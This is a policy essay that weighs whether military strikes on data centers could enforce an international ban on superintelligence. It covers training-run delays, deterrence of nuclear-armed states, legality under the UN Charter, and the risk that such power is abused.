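Suppose a state has 100,000 H100s in one large data center and another 10,000 elsewhere, and needs a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP to build something dangerous. The large site would take about nine and a half months to finish the run. If other states destroy it after six months, 37% of the work remains.

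If the engineers kept a recent copy of the weights somewhere else, the surviving 10,000 chips would need almost three years to finish the run. Without a copy, the run would have to start again and would take eight years. But if the state could get another 100,000 chips, it might lose only about four months. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI set up 100,000 Nvidia chips in a former factory in Memphis in 122 days.

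The value of the strike depends mostly on whether the state can replace its chips. The strike might delay the project by more than two and a half years if chip controls hold, but by only four months if they leak, and the coalition would risk a war either way.

Better algorithms would shorten the longer delay. If the state's researchers made training three times as efficient every year and could apply the improvements to the unfinished run, the 10,000 surviving chips would finish in about 16 months instead of three years. The coalition would also have to disrupt the research, which bombing would do poorly.

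If the state keeps good backups, an early strike also achieves more than a late one, because more of the training run remains. But the evidence is weakest early on, when the attackers may have seen only a large building and a purchase of chips. By the time they can prove what the project is for, much of the work may be finished and safely copied. Destroying the large data centers could still limit how many copies of a finished model the state could use, since the model needs chips to run. But a few servers in a basement could run some copies.

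### Bombing the wrong place

In the 2026 war, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, in southern Iran. American forces were using Maven, a Palantir targeting system that helped them hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports that cite American officials and attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). By late November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

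Unlike the attackers in the Minab strike, those enforcing an AI ban would probably have only one or two targets and weeks to study them. The extra time should help if the Minab strike happened because officers were working too fast with old information. If it happened because nobody listened to warnings, more time would help only if someone had the authority to call off the attack. Governments drafting a treaty should want to know which explanation is correct, but they can't yet tell.

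Attackers can also hit the intended building but be wrong about its purpose. On August 20, 1998, American cruise missiles destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan. The CIA had a soil sample that it thought contained a nerve gas ingredient. The United States never produced convincing proof that the factory made chemical weapons, and Sudan lost one of its main sources of medicine.

This mistake would be easier to make with a data center, because one that trains a banned model can look ordinary from outside. RUSI notes that armed forces cannot reliably tell whether, or how much, an enemy is using a large commercial data center, because cloud companies do not disclose who their clients are or where they store each client's data. Inspectors could find out, but a coalition is most likely to consider an attack after a state has refused to admit them.

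Few people work in a data center, so a precise strike at night might kill nobody. The larger danger to civilians comes afterward, when they may lose services they depend on and the two sides may go to war. The 2025 campaign against Iran lasted 12 days, but the war that began in 2026 had not permanently ended nine months later.

### Repeated attacks and the threat of them

Defenders of strikes can accept that each one only causes a delay. They can argue that even six months is a good result if someone is willing to strike again, because the delays add up as long as the coalition can find and destroy every new data center before it finishes a dangerous training run. Israel has taken roughly this approach to Iran's nuclear program, using sabotage, assassinations and air strikes over more than fifteen years, and there is still no verified Iranian bomb.

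Attacks get harder to repeat as the target learns from each one. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* finds that strikes may halt a program temporarily, but can also drive it underground and give the attackers a false sense of security. A hidden AI project could also shrink as algorithms improve, whereas a bomb always needs several kilograms of uranium or plutonium. The coalition would need better intelligence every year to achieve the same result.

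The other defense is that a credible threat might make attacks unnecessary. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* argues that even a leader who did not fear superintelligence would hesitate to defy an alliance that included the United States, China and Russia and saw the project as a threat to its survival. It cites the American strike on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent. That strike shows that a government will bomb another country over a technology it fears, but it is poor evidence that such attacks bring compliance, since Iran responded by shutting out inspectors and the attackers went back to war within a year.

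Better evidence for deterrence comes from 2003. Libya gave up its nuclear program that December, nine months after the United States invaded Iraq, and American intelligence later concluded that Iran had also stopped designing a weapon that year. Both countries were under other kinds of pressure, and Libya had been negotiating before the invasion, so it is unclear how much the threat of force contributed. That threat was also to overthrow the government, which the MIRI draft forbids in its article on Protective Actions. A leader who expected to lose only a data center might risk defying the ban.

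A coalition that threatened strikes would also have to plan for retaliation against its own data centers. Iran, which has few AI data centers while its neighbors have many, published a list of 29 technology sites in the region that it planned to strike. The MIRI draft would gather members' chips in large declared facilities, which would give a defector with drones many valuable targets. Members would therefore have to pay for air defenses before they could safely threaten to attack anyone.

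## What if the defecting state has nuclear weapons?

The leading AI companies are almost all American or Chinese, and the countries closest behind include Britain and France. All four countries have nuclear weapons, so the states most able to break a ban are also among the most dangerous to attack.

### The argument over "nuclear exchange"

In a 2023 essay for TIME, Yudkowsky endorsed airstrikes on rogue data centers and called on governments to declare that stopping AI from killing everyone was "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange". He also wanted allied nuclear powers to say they would "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to make large training runs less likely.

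VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* reported that Yudkowsky wanted to threaten uncooperative countries with nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the risk that the other side would respond to a conventional strike with nuclear weapons. He still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. The article's headline is closer to his essay than the article's first paragraphs are, since Yudkowsky did rank preventing extinction above preventing nuclear war.

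He gave Russia as an example. If Britain, the United States and China believed that a large Russian computing cluster might kill everyone, he wrote, they would not let Russia build it, even if they were certain of nuclear retaliation. He thought a clear warning mattered even if their fear of AI was mistaken, because Russia could still end up in a war by assuming that they would back down.

Critics answered that this is still nuclear brinkmanship. One asked readers to imagine Xi Jinping giving the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI and ban AI research, or face airstrikes on Silicon Valley. The critic put the chance that Washington would comply below 1%, because American leaders would suspect a bluff and fear that giving in would invite more ultimatums. They would probably speed up their AI research and hide the data centers. When the six months ran out, China would have to back down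 or start a war.

"Brinkmanship" is a fair description of Yudkowsky's proposal. The strategist Thomas Schelling used the word for deliberately creating a risk of war that neither side fully controls, and Yudkowsky openly accepts such a risk. The imagined ultimatum describes his proposal less fairly, because in it one rival orders the other to disarm alone, while Yudkowsky wants a coalition whose members have stopped their own training runs. That would make the demand easier to accept, but a proud government might still refuse it.

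### Would a nuclear power believe the threat?

Most criticism of sabotage as a deterrent concerns its political credibility, according to *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI*. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) call a commitment credible if adversaries believe the state will keep it. In game theory, they add, adversaries believe it because keeping it would still be rational when the time came. A threat to bomb a nuclear power can easily fail this test, because the coalition would have to act only after the threat had failed to deter, and an attack might provoke a nuclear war that reached its own cities.

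A guest on a podcast hosted by Luisa Rodriguez describes contests between nuclear powers as a "balance of nerves", in which the side that cares more and will run more risk tends to win, even if it is weaker. This limits what anyone can demand from a nuclear-armed state, especially on matters such as its territory or its government's survival. In a dispute over superintelligence, the coalition might fear extinction while the defector feared foreign domination. The coalition would have the stronger motive only if its leaders believed in the danger, and the defector would have to recognize that they did.

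The Cuban missile crisis shows that such a threat can succeed. In October 1962 President Kennedy demanded that the Soviet Union remove its nuclear missiles from Cuba. He reportedly put the chance of war between one in three and even. Nikita Khrushchev gave way after 13 days, but in return Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. The Soviet Union also kept its arsenal at home, whereas a ban on superintelligence would require a defector to stop a project on its own soil.

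In 1969 the Soviet Union threatened something closer to an attack on a data center. After Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards, Moscow hinted that it might bomb China's nuclear sites, and a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react. China had tested its first nuclear bomb five years earlier and had far fewer weapons than the Soviet Union. The threat frightened Chinese leaders into border talks, and they left Beijing for fear of a surprise attack. But the Soviet Union never struck, and China went on building nuclear weapons.

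In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates how a similar confrontation over AI might go if the United States were ahead. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, Delaney gives a 60% chance that China would delay the American project by at least six months through sabotage or attacks, and if that happened, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of the whole sequence is therefore about 25%. The last estimate also implies a 40% chance that the United States would not back down after the sabotage or attacks, which might lead to a larger war.

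Delaney thinks Washington might dismiss Chinese threats because China has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them. China could show that it was serious by starting with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage. A coalition threatening China could do the same, but each step would also give China a chance to retaliate.

### Would it believe that the attack will stop there?

Even if a nuclear power believes the threat, it also has to believe that the attackers want only to destroy its AI chips. If it suspects that they want to overthrow its government or destroy its nuclear weapons, it has a reason to use those weapons before it loses them.

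CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by the former White House official Jacob Stokes, recommends that officials rehearse when and how Washington could intervene to keep China from building AGI. At an online event in September 2026, Stokes discussed options ranging from diplomacy to strikes on Chinese data centers, and acknowledged that strikes could lead to all-out war, according to the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026). The arms analyst William Hartung called the idea extremely reckless.

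In *胡锡进：若美军事打击中国数据中心，应反击其本土目标*, Hu Xijin (2026) wrote that China should treat an American strike on its data centers as a declaration of war. He proposed that China first hit American bases and data centers in the Asia-Pacific, then targets in the United States, perhaps with an intercontinental missile carrying a conventional warhead. The president would have about half an hour to guess whether the warhead was nuclear, because radar could not show this.

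Hu is a retired newspaper editor with no official position, and says he wants to deter a war. China's declared policy is more restrained. Liang (2026) reports that China repeated in November 2025 that it would never use nuclear weapons first, though American intelligence believes China has put missiles in a third of the silos at its new bases. Russia has made no such promise, and its 2024 doctrine allows a nuclear response to a conventional attack that critically threatens its sovereignty or territory. The United States has not ruled out using nuclear weapons first either.

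If a data center used for AI also helped track enemy missiles, bombing it might look like the start of a nuclear attack. James Acton, a nuclear policy researcher, warned in 2018 that conventional attacks on systems with both nuclear and non-nuclear uses could cause an unintended nuclear war. AI could make the target state's fear worse. In a commentary for LawAI, Goldstein and Salib consider the possibility that one country's AGI could disable another's nuclear arsenal. A government that lost its own AI to an attack might therefore expect to lose its arsenal next.

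The attackers could promise to stop, but Patell and Guest explain why states might not believe such a promise. They study how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A state that gains enormous power may no longer care about penalties that once restrained it, and a new government may not share its predecessor's intentions. If the United States bombed China's AI chips while American companies kept training, each strike would increase American power and make the promise less believable. Members of a ban could make a more believable promise if they had stopped their own projects and let China verify that they had. Stokes's scenario has no such reassurance, because CNAS considers how to stop China from getting AGI and recommends that the United States prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first.

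Recent wars show that nuclear powers can suffer serious attacks without using their nuclear weapons. On May 7, 2025, India fired missiles at nine sites in Pakistan and called the attack measured and non-escalatory. Within three days the two countries were striking each other's air bases, but they agreed to a ceasefire on May 10. Three weeks later, Ukrainian drones destroyed long-range bombers that Russia could have used to deliver nuclear weapons, and Russia retaliated with conventional weapons. But the fighting between India and Pakistan also shows how quickly a limited attack can escalate, and neither Pakistan nor Russia believed it was losing its only chance to avoid domination by a superintelligence.

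### Weighing extinction against nuclear war

Arguments over whether to strike a nuclear power often rest on an unstated comparison of expected harm. Let *x* be the chance that the project ends in extinction, *s* the share of that risk that a strike removes, *n* the added chance of nuclear war, and *k* the harm of nuclear war relative to extinction. If extinction counts as 1, leaving the project alone has an expected harm of *x*. Attacking it has an expected harm of *x*(1 − *s*) + *nk*. The strike therefore reduces expected harm only if

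*s* · *x* > *n* · *k*.

Suppose a strike adds a 20% chance of nuclear war, and a nuclear war would be one tenth as bad as extinction. If the strike removes half the risk from the project, *x* must exceed 0.2 × 0.1 ÷ 0.5, or 4%. If it only delays the project and removes a tenth of that risk, *x* must exceed 20%. The table shows the threshold for other values.

| Added chance of nuclear war (*n*) | Harm relative to extinction (*k*) | Minimum *x* if the strike removes half the risk | Minimum *x* if it removes a tenth |
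|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1 | 0.4% | 2% |
| 20% | 0.1 | 4% | 20% |
| 50% | 0.1 | 10% | 50% |
| 20% | 0.6 | 24% | Over 100%, so never |

The two sides disagree most openly about *x*. A commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an online copy of Yudkowsky's essay, thought nearly everyone would call his proposals deranged if the risk were about 1%, and would support drastic action if it were over 50%. But *x* is the risk from one particular project, which is lower than the risk from superintelligence in general. Suppose a government thinks a superintelligence would have a 10% chance of killing everyone. If there is an even chance that the suspicious building houses such a project, and an even chance that the project would succeed, *x* is 2.5%. If the government instead thinks a superintelligence would have a 95% chance of killing everyone, *x* is about 24%.

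The value of *k* depends partly on ethics. A 2022 study in Nature Food by Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated that a full nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine. That is over 60% of everyone alive, so *k* would be about 0.6 for someone who counts only living people. Someone who also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent might put it far below 0.1, if the survivors could rebuild. Other researchers doubt that burning cities would darken the sky enough to cause such a famine, and a war with China would probably involve fewer weapons.

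Defenders of strikes can also argue that *n* is small, because it includes only the risk that the strike adds, and a race to superintelligence might cause a nuclear war anyway. Patell and Guest think states might accept a risk of nuclear war to stop a rival from threatening their survival. Critics can answer that *s* might be negative. If the strike led the defector to hide its project, expel inspectors and take fewer precautions, it would raise the risk of extinction, and no value of *x* could justify the strike.

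The formula also shows why threats are hard to believe. If *x* is 10% and a strike would only delay the project, striking removes 1 percentage point of extinction risk but adds expected harm equivalent to 2 points. A rational coalition would not strike, but it might still threaten to. If the threat had an even chance of stopping the project peacefully, it would remove 5 points of risk on average, against an average net loss of half a point from having to carry it out. The defector can do the same calculation, conclude that the coalition is bluffing, and continue the project.

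### Why many people reject this calculation

None of the four numbers comes from experience, so anyone can choose values that give the answer they want. A modest change to two of them can make a strike seem disastrous rather than obligatory. Leaders who convince themselves that *x* is close to 100% could justify almost any conventional war, and perhaps even a nuclear war.

The mathematician John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, made this kind of mistake around 1950, when he favored attacking the Soviet Union before it could build a large nuclear arsenal. He thought war was inevitable and that it was better to fight it early. Truman and Eisenhower both rejected preventive war, and the war he predicted never came. CISAC's *Today's AI Threat* warns that treating AI as equivalent to a nuclear attack could repeat the all-or-nothing thinking behind the most dangerous parts of the arms race.

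The formula also leaves out what happens after a nuclear war. One commenter pointed out that people sometimes treat nuclear war as a reset button for AI risk, but the survivors might start building AI again, with less trust between countries and a deep hatred of the AI safety movement that had caused the war. Many people also think it is wrong, whatever the expected harm, to kill workers in a foreign data center because of a danger that may not exist.

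These are good reasons to distrust the calculation, but governments still have to weigh the trade-off. Refusing to attack is also a risk, and Kennedy took a grave risk during the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962 without using a formula to calculate it. He chose well in ordering a naval blockade instead of the airstrikes that many of his advisers first recommended, because the blockade gave Khrushchev time to retreat. A coalition facing a nuclear-armed defector should want a similar option, short of an attack, that gives the defector time to back down.

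### Ways to avoid the choice

The kill switches and renewable chip licenses that MIRI's drafters considered could stop a project without a missile strike. If both governments had to renew a license every 30 days, either could halt a cluster of 100,000 H100s within 30 days by refusing. In that time, the cluster could complete about a tenth of a 10²⁷ FLOP training run. Daily licenses would work faster, but a broken communications link could then shut down AI services at hospitals and banks within a day.

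The chips would need locks that even a government with its own chip engineers could not remove. Scher and colleagues think inspectors would first have to find the chips and gain physical access to them, since owners could otherwise refuse to update the chips' built-in software. A partial precedent dates from around 1960, when American nuclear missiles based in Britain needed a British and an American officer to turn separate keys. But those countries were allies, while China and the United States would each fear that the other might use the switch in a trade dispute or at the start of a war, or that hackers might steal the codes.

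Sharing control more widely would reduce this danger. If five states issued licenses and any three were enough to keep the chips running, no single rival could shut them down. But a defector could also keep its chips running if three of the issuing states were friendly to it. No switch would help against hidden chips or a nuclear power that had never joined.

Another option is to put each power's largest data centers in a third country, which could cut the electricity if the owner broke the ban. If the host failed to act, other states could destroy the chips without attacking the owner's homeland. Remote training is practical. ByteDance and Alibaba already rely on it, according to Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions*.

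Both powers would have to trust the host, and the host would have to be willing to defy either of them. They would also have to move nearly all their large clusters abroad, including those that their armed forces wanted to keep at home. After seeing Russia's central bank reserves frozen, they might be reluctant to keep anything so valuable abroad. The host would also need strong air defenses. Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf suggest that a state can attack a nuclear power's property abroad without provoking nuclear retaliation, but the United States and Iran were already at war.

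Early warning might make both measures less necessary by giving governments time to talk. Those governments would need to agree on a red line that inspectors could measure, such as a limit on the size of a cluster or on how much of it was running automated AI research. CNAS recommends tracking the inputs to AGI and the performance of the best models, and wants the United States to discuss AGI with China through diplomatic channels.

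Nuclear tests are much easier to detect than AI projects. In 1949 American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* contrasts that detection with the surprise over DeepSeek. An AI project may give off no such signal, so early warning would require access to data centers and researchers before a crisis began. A warning in the first month of a nine-month training run would leave time to negotiate or refuse to renew a license. If the warning came in the eighth month, governments without an off-switch might have to choose between attacking a nuclear power and letting the training run finish.

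## Would strikes be lawful, and could the power be abused?

Even if a coalition could destroy a data center without starting a nuclear war, it would need a legal basis for the attack, partly because allies may refuse to help with a war they consider illegal. *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force* (D’Alessandra, 2026) reports that many American allies doubted the legality of the 2026 attack on Iran and would not let the United States launch strikes from bases on their territory. A coalition enforcing a ban on superintelligence might need those bases too.

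### What the UN Charter allows

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits states from using or threatening force against each other. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that a threat is illegal if carrying it out would be illegal. The MIRI draft relies on announcing that members may attack, so if the strikes would be unlawful, the deterrent probably is too.

Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Security Council can authorize force against any state that it considers a threat to international peace, even one that has not attacked anyone or signed the ban. The Council could also pass a resolution extending the ban to states that refused to join. There is a precedent in Resolution 1540, which in 2004 required every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists, whichever treaties it had joined.

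A Security Council resolution authorizing force needs nine of 15 votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. Each of the five can veto enforcement against itself or an ally. The Council could therefore authorize a strike on a mid-sized country without an ally among them, but not on the countries most able to build superintelligence. If Russia stayed outside the ban, it could block strikes on other states too.

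Without the Council's authorization, a coalition would have to claim self-defense. Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself, or to help defend another state, "if an armed attack occurs". On the strictest reading, the state has to wait for the attack. Most lawyers think it may act slightly earlier, if an attack is imminent. They trace this rule to 1837, when British forces crossed from Canada into the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, a steamer that was supplying Canadian rebels. The American Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, later insisted that the need for self-defense must be "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

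According to Chatham House's *With Iran attacks, President Trump is making the use of force* (2026), a first strike is lawful only if the enemy has decided to attack and has prepared its forces to do so immediately. The article's example is Israel's first strike on Egypt in 1967, though historians still argue about whether Egypt was going to attack.

Some lawyers judge whether a first strike is lawful less by how soon the attack will come than by how soon the last chance to stop it will pass. Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel's Action Against Iran Under International Law* supports this "last window of opportunity" test for terrorism and weapons of mass destruction, where waiting could be catastrophic. Opinio Juris' *The "Last Window of Opportunity" Test Is Not the Law* (2025) rejects it. Even this wider test is demanding. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, applied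 it to Israel's June 2025 attack on Iran and found that Iran's leaders would have to be irrevocably committed to a nuclear attack, and Israel would have to have no peaceful way left to prevent it.

### Is building superintelligence an attack?

Training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, consider it "extremely unlikely" that China's AI development could count as an imminent armed attack on the United States. They were writing about military and economic competition, not the risk of human extinction. That risk is in one way harder to fit into the law, because extinction would probably be an accident. If a government builds superintelligence to cure cancer and then loses control of it, no state has decided to attack anyone.

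The best argument for the other side is that superintelligence fits the last-window test better than nuclear weapons do. A government that builds a bomb still has to decide to use it, and other states can deter it from doing so for decades. If MIRI is right, a superintelligence could kill everyone without any further decision by the government that built it, and nobody could stop it. Deciding to finish the project would then commit the government to causing the harm, and the last chance to prevent it would come before the project was complete.

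This argument would persuade few governments today because it depends on facts that experts dispute. The coalition would have to show that the project was likely to succeed, that the result was likely to be lethal, and that acting a month later would be too late. A breach of the treaty's training limit would be a good reason for an inspection but weak evidence of an imminent catastrophe, because companies have already trained dozens of models above that limit without producing a superintelligence.

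In 1996 the International Court of Justice could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be illegal in an extreme case of self-defense, when a state's survival was at stake. Supporters of strikes could argue that superintelligence threatens every state's survival. However, the court was considering how a state may defend itself rather than how early it may start doing so.

A coalition could also plead necessity, which can excuse a state for breaking a rule if that was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. Necessity doesn't require an attacker, so it suits an accidental catastrophe better than self-defense does. But it cannot excuse breaching a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states may not set it aside, and most lawyers consider the ban on aggression one.

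*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that international law already obliges states to regulate AI and cooperate against the threat of extinction. Such an obligation would help to justify a treaty, or a lawsuit against a government that failed to regulate its AI companies, but it would not give other states a right to bomb those companies.

The builder might also be a company whose government won't stop it. *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies* (Terranova, 2023) describes a controversial doctrine that lets a state attack a private group abroad if the host government is "unwilling or unable" to deal with it. The United States used this doctrine to justify bombing Islamic State in Syria. But the doctrine applies to groups that have carried out an armed attack, so it would not cover a laboratory that had only trained a model.

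### What joining the treaty changes

A party to the MIRI draft would have agreed in advance that other members may use force against an illegal project on its territory. Consent normally makes force lawful. In 2014, for example, Iraq asked the United States to bomb Islamic State on Iraqi soil. But Iraq wanted the bombing when it happened. A government whose data center is about to be hit will object, whatever an earlier government signed, and lawyers disagree about whether the earlier consent still counts. The government could also argue that no treaty can waive a state's protection from attack, because a treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm is void.

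The African Union's founding treaty gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state to stop genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. In December 2015 the Union planned to send 5,000 troops to Burundi, but it dropped the plan after Burundi's government objected.

Cyprus is a more worrying precedent. When the island became independent in 1960, Britain, Greece and Turkey signed a treaty that let each act alone with the "sole aim" of restoring the constitutional order. Turkey cited this treaty when it invaded in 1974, after a coup backed by Greece's military government. It occupied more than a third of the island, and Turkish troops are still there. The MIRI draft also limits force to a single purpose, and a powerful member might ignore the limit in the same way.

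The treaty provides no legal basis for striking a state that never signed it. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty cannot create obligations for a state without its consent. Members may promise one another not to treat a strike on an outsider as aggression, but this does not make the strike lawful. D'Alessandra explains that if the strike is aggression, every other state has a duty not to assist it, and that the UN Charter overrides any conflicting treaty. The coalition proposal, which would treat extremely dangerous AI research as equivalent to an armed attack, has the same weakness because outsiders would not have agreed to that definition.

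Scher and colleagues cite Chapter VII of the UN Charter as a precedent for writing protective force into law, and note that North Korea faced UN sanctions after leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In both cases the authority comes from the Security Council, whose decisions bind every UN member. Neither case shows that a smaller group of states can act against an outsider on its own authority.

It is less clear whether force would be lawful against a state that has withdrawn. Withdrawal usually ends a state's obligations unless the treaty provides otherwise, and the MIRI draft would keep former members subject to force. A court might enforce the duty to surrender chips during the notice period, but it would probably be more reluctant to hold that a state had permanently given up its protection from attack.

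Treaty membership makes a clearer difference to whether sabotage is lawful. When a state breaks a treaty, the states it has injured may take countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be illegal and must not involve force. Corn and Jensen think that secretly corrupting the data used to train an AI would rarely count as force. It could still be illegal coercion if it were meant to dictate another country's choices, and sabotage under a ban would have that purpose. It might be a lawful countermeasure against a member that cheated, but the coalition would not have that justification against a state that never signed, because that state has broken no promise. Sabotage that physically destroyed chips would probably count as force whether or not the state had signed.

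### How governments reacted to earlier strikes

Yudkowsky cites Israel's 1981 attack on the Osirak reactor as a precedent for striking states outside the ban, but the UN Security Council condemned the attack twelve days later. Its *Resolution 487* (1981) called the attack a "clear violation" of the UN Charter and a serious threat to the system of nuclear inspections. All 15 members, including the United States, voted for the resolution, but the Council did not impose sanctions on Israel.

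Responses to the attack on Iran in June 2025 were more divided. Just Security reports that the United States, France and Germany reaffirmed Israel's right to defend itself, while the law professor Marko Milanovic thought the attack was almost certainly illegal.

When Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres, Russia and Pakistan condemned the strikes. The Security Council's five European members did not condemn them outright, according to PassBlue's *UN Security Council Falls Short of Fully Condemning US-Israeli Attack on Iran* (2026). On March 11 the Council voted 13 to 0, with Russia and China abstaining, to condemn Iran's retaliation against its neighbors. The resolution had 135 co-sponsors and did not mention the United States or Israel, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *UN Security Council Resolution Condemning Iranian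 Attacks on Gulf States*. A Russian draft on the wider crisis failed, according to Global Issues' *Security Council adopts Gulf-backed resolution condemning Iran attacks; Russia bid fails* (2026).

This restraint has not made preventive strikes legal. Terry Gill, a professor of military law, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025) that silence or expressions of "understanding" cannot create a new right to attack weapons programs. The governments also had other reasons to stay quiet. Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group told PassBlue that European countries wanted to keep the United States involved in their security and had limited sympathy for Iran.

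A coalition that attacked an unpopular government might therefore face few penalties. But if reactions depend so much on who attacks whom, they are a poor check on abuse. European governments would almost certainly have objected more strongly to a Chinese strike on a data center in Germany, even if China had better evidence.

Gill thinks governments have sometimes tolerated force without a clear legal basis. His examples are the American naval quarantine of Cuba in 1962, NATO's 1999 bombing campaign over Kosovo, and perhaps Israel's 2007 strike on Syria. He argues that in each case negotiation had almost no chance of succeeding and the force was limited to what the emergency required. A strike on one data center, after its owner had refused inspections and talks, might meet those conditions. The 2026 attack on Iran did not meet them, because it came between rounds of negotiations and its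 opening strikes killed the country's supreme leader.

A successful strike can also weaken the legal case for another. The Israeli scholars Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen, whom D'Alessandra quotes, considered Iran's nuclear threat less imminent in 2026 because the 2025 attack had set the program back. Similarly, each time a coalition destroyed a state's largest cluster, it would find it harder to argue that its next strike was the last chance to prevent superintelligence.

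### Iraq's missing weapons

The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in March 2003 to remove weapons that turned out not to exist. In November 2002 the Security Council had given Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm, but it never explicitly authorized the invasion. The two governments argued that Iraq's violations had revived the Council's 1990 authorization of force, issued during Iraq's occupation of Kuwait. France and Russia disagreed, and the UN inspectors working in Iraq wanted more time. More than 100,000 Iraqi civilians died in the invasion and the years of violence that followed.

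The episode still damages American credibility. When the Security Council met about Iran in February 2026, Russia's delegate brought up the false claims of 2003, according to Iran Watch's *Iran Strikes Could Trigger Wider Conflict in Middle East, Secretary-General Warns* (2026).

The MIRI draft's ban on regime change is the safeguard that would have made the most difference in Iraq in 2003. President Bush demanded that Saddam Hussein leave the country, and the invasion overthrew him. Under the draft, the United States could have attacked only suspected weapons sites. It would still have bombed Iraq over weapons Iraq did not have, but probably with far fewer deaths.

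The requirement to publish a statement would have achieved little before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, because Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the American case to the Security Council at length. Part of that case came from an Iraqi asylum seeker in Germany, code-named Curveball, who said he had worked on mobile biological weapons laboratories and later admitted that he had lied. The MIRI draft would offer asylum to informants and mentions that states could also pay them. Both incentives would help expose hidden data centers, but they would also give people a reason to make false reports. A party should have to let other members question its informants before it relies on them to justify a strike.

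The duty to stop protects a guilty state better than an innocent one, because a state with hidden chips can surrender them and a wrongly accused state has none to surrender. Iraq secretly destroyed undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and could not prove it. American investigators did not conclude until 2004 that there were no stockpiles, even though their army occupied the country. Unless the coalition certified that the dangerous work had stopped, the attack would end only when the attacker decided that the threat was gone, and a government that had gone to war by mistake might be slow to admit it.

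The later review is weak against the United States and China, since either could veto a finding against itself. The International Court of Justice would be more independent. The Chemical Weapons Convention encourages members to take disputes there, but the MIRI draft's articles on disputes and force do not mention the court. The court's rulings are hard to enforce against a great power. In 1986 it found that the United States had illegally used force against Nicaragua, and the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. A ruling would still help other governments decide whom to believe.

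The draft could also use a rule about inspections, which are not among the measures it lists for a party to try before using force. If the treaty prohibited attacks on a suspected site while inspectors had full access to it, a falsely accused government would have a way to clear itself. A guilty government could admit the inspectors and then delay them, so the rule would need short deadlines.

Iraq may have been mostly an honest mistake, but governments can also lie. D'Alessandra notes that Russia justified its 2022 invasion of Ukraine partly with a baseless claim of genocide. Outsiders would find a claim about secret AI research harder to check than that one. The ban on annexation might not protect Taiwan, because Beijing already considers the island part of China and could describe seizing Taiwan's data centers as enforcement on Chinese territory.

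A government could also use the ban to protect its own lead. CNAS discussed strikes on Chinese data centers as a way to keep China from building AGI first. The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026) treats the idea as potentially causing serious harm, including escalation. Strikes to enforce a ban could use the same missiles against the same data centers. The treaty could reduce this risk of abuse by denying any party the right to attack unless it let inspectors confirm its own compliance.

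### Two powers policing the rest

Many governments would probably object to the MIRI draft because the United States and China would run it. The two could change the treaty without asking the other members. Other members could propose amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but the Executive Council would not have to adopt anything they suggested. A member that disliked a change could leave only by giving up its large chip clusters.

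The United States proposed a similar idea, the Baruch Plan, in 1946. An international authority would have controlled atomic energy, no state could have vetoed punishments for violations, and the United States would have given up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union refused, partly because it expected the United States and its allies to dominate the authority. Countries outside the two-member Council would have the same worry about Washington and Beijing.

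A ban on superintelligence would be fairer than the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in one respect. That treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to its other members, whereas the MIRI draft would stop the United States and China from building superintelligence too. As the leaders in AI, they would also give up the most. But they would still have most of the world's AI chips, and because they have nuclear weapons, attacking them would be much more dangerous than attacking almost any other member.

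Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, so every state has an interest in enforcement. Members would also get supervised access to AI chips, while outsiders would not. They admit that authoritarian governments could misuse parts of the agreement, such as the tracking of researchers, but think the current race is worse because it could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in the world.

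The shared danger is a good reason for a ban to cover every state, but not for putting two of them in charge. Brazil and Indonesia would be in as much danger as the United States, and they would have less to gain from crippling a leading competitor. The coalition would offer countries access to chips, which is a real benefit, but it would also have stopped them from buying chips freely. The drafters expect to add states with significant power or leverage over AI to the Council. That might bring in the Netherlands and Japan, but probably not most of Africa or Latin America.

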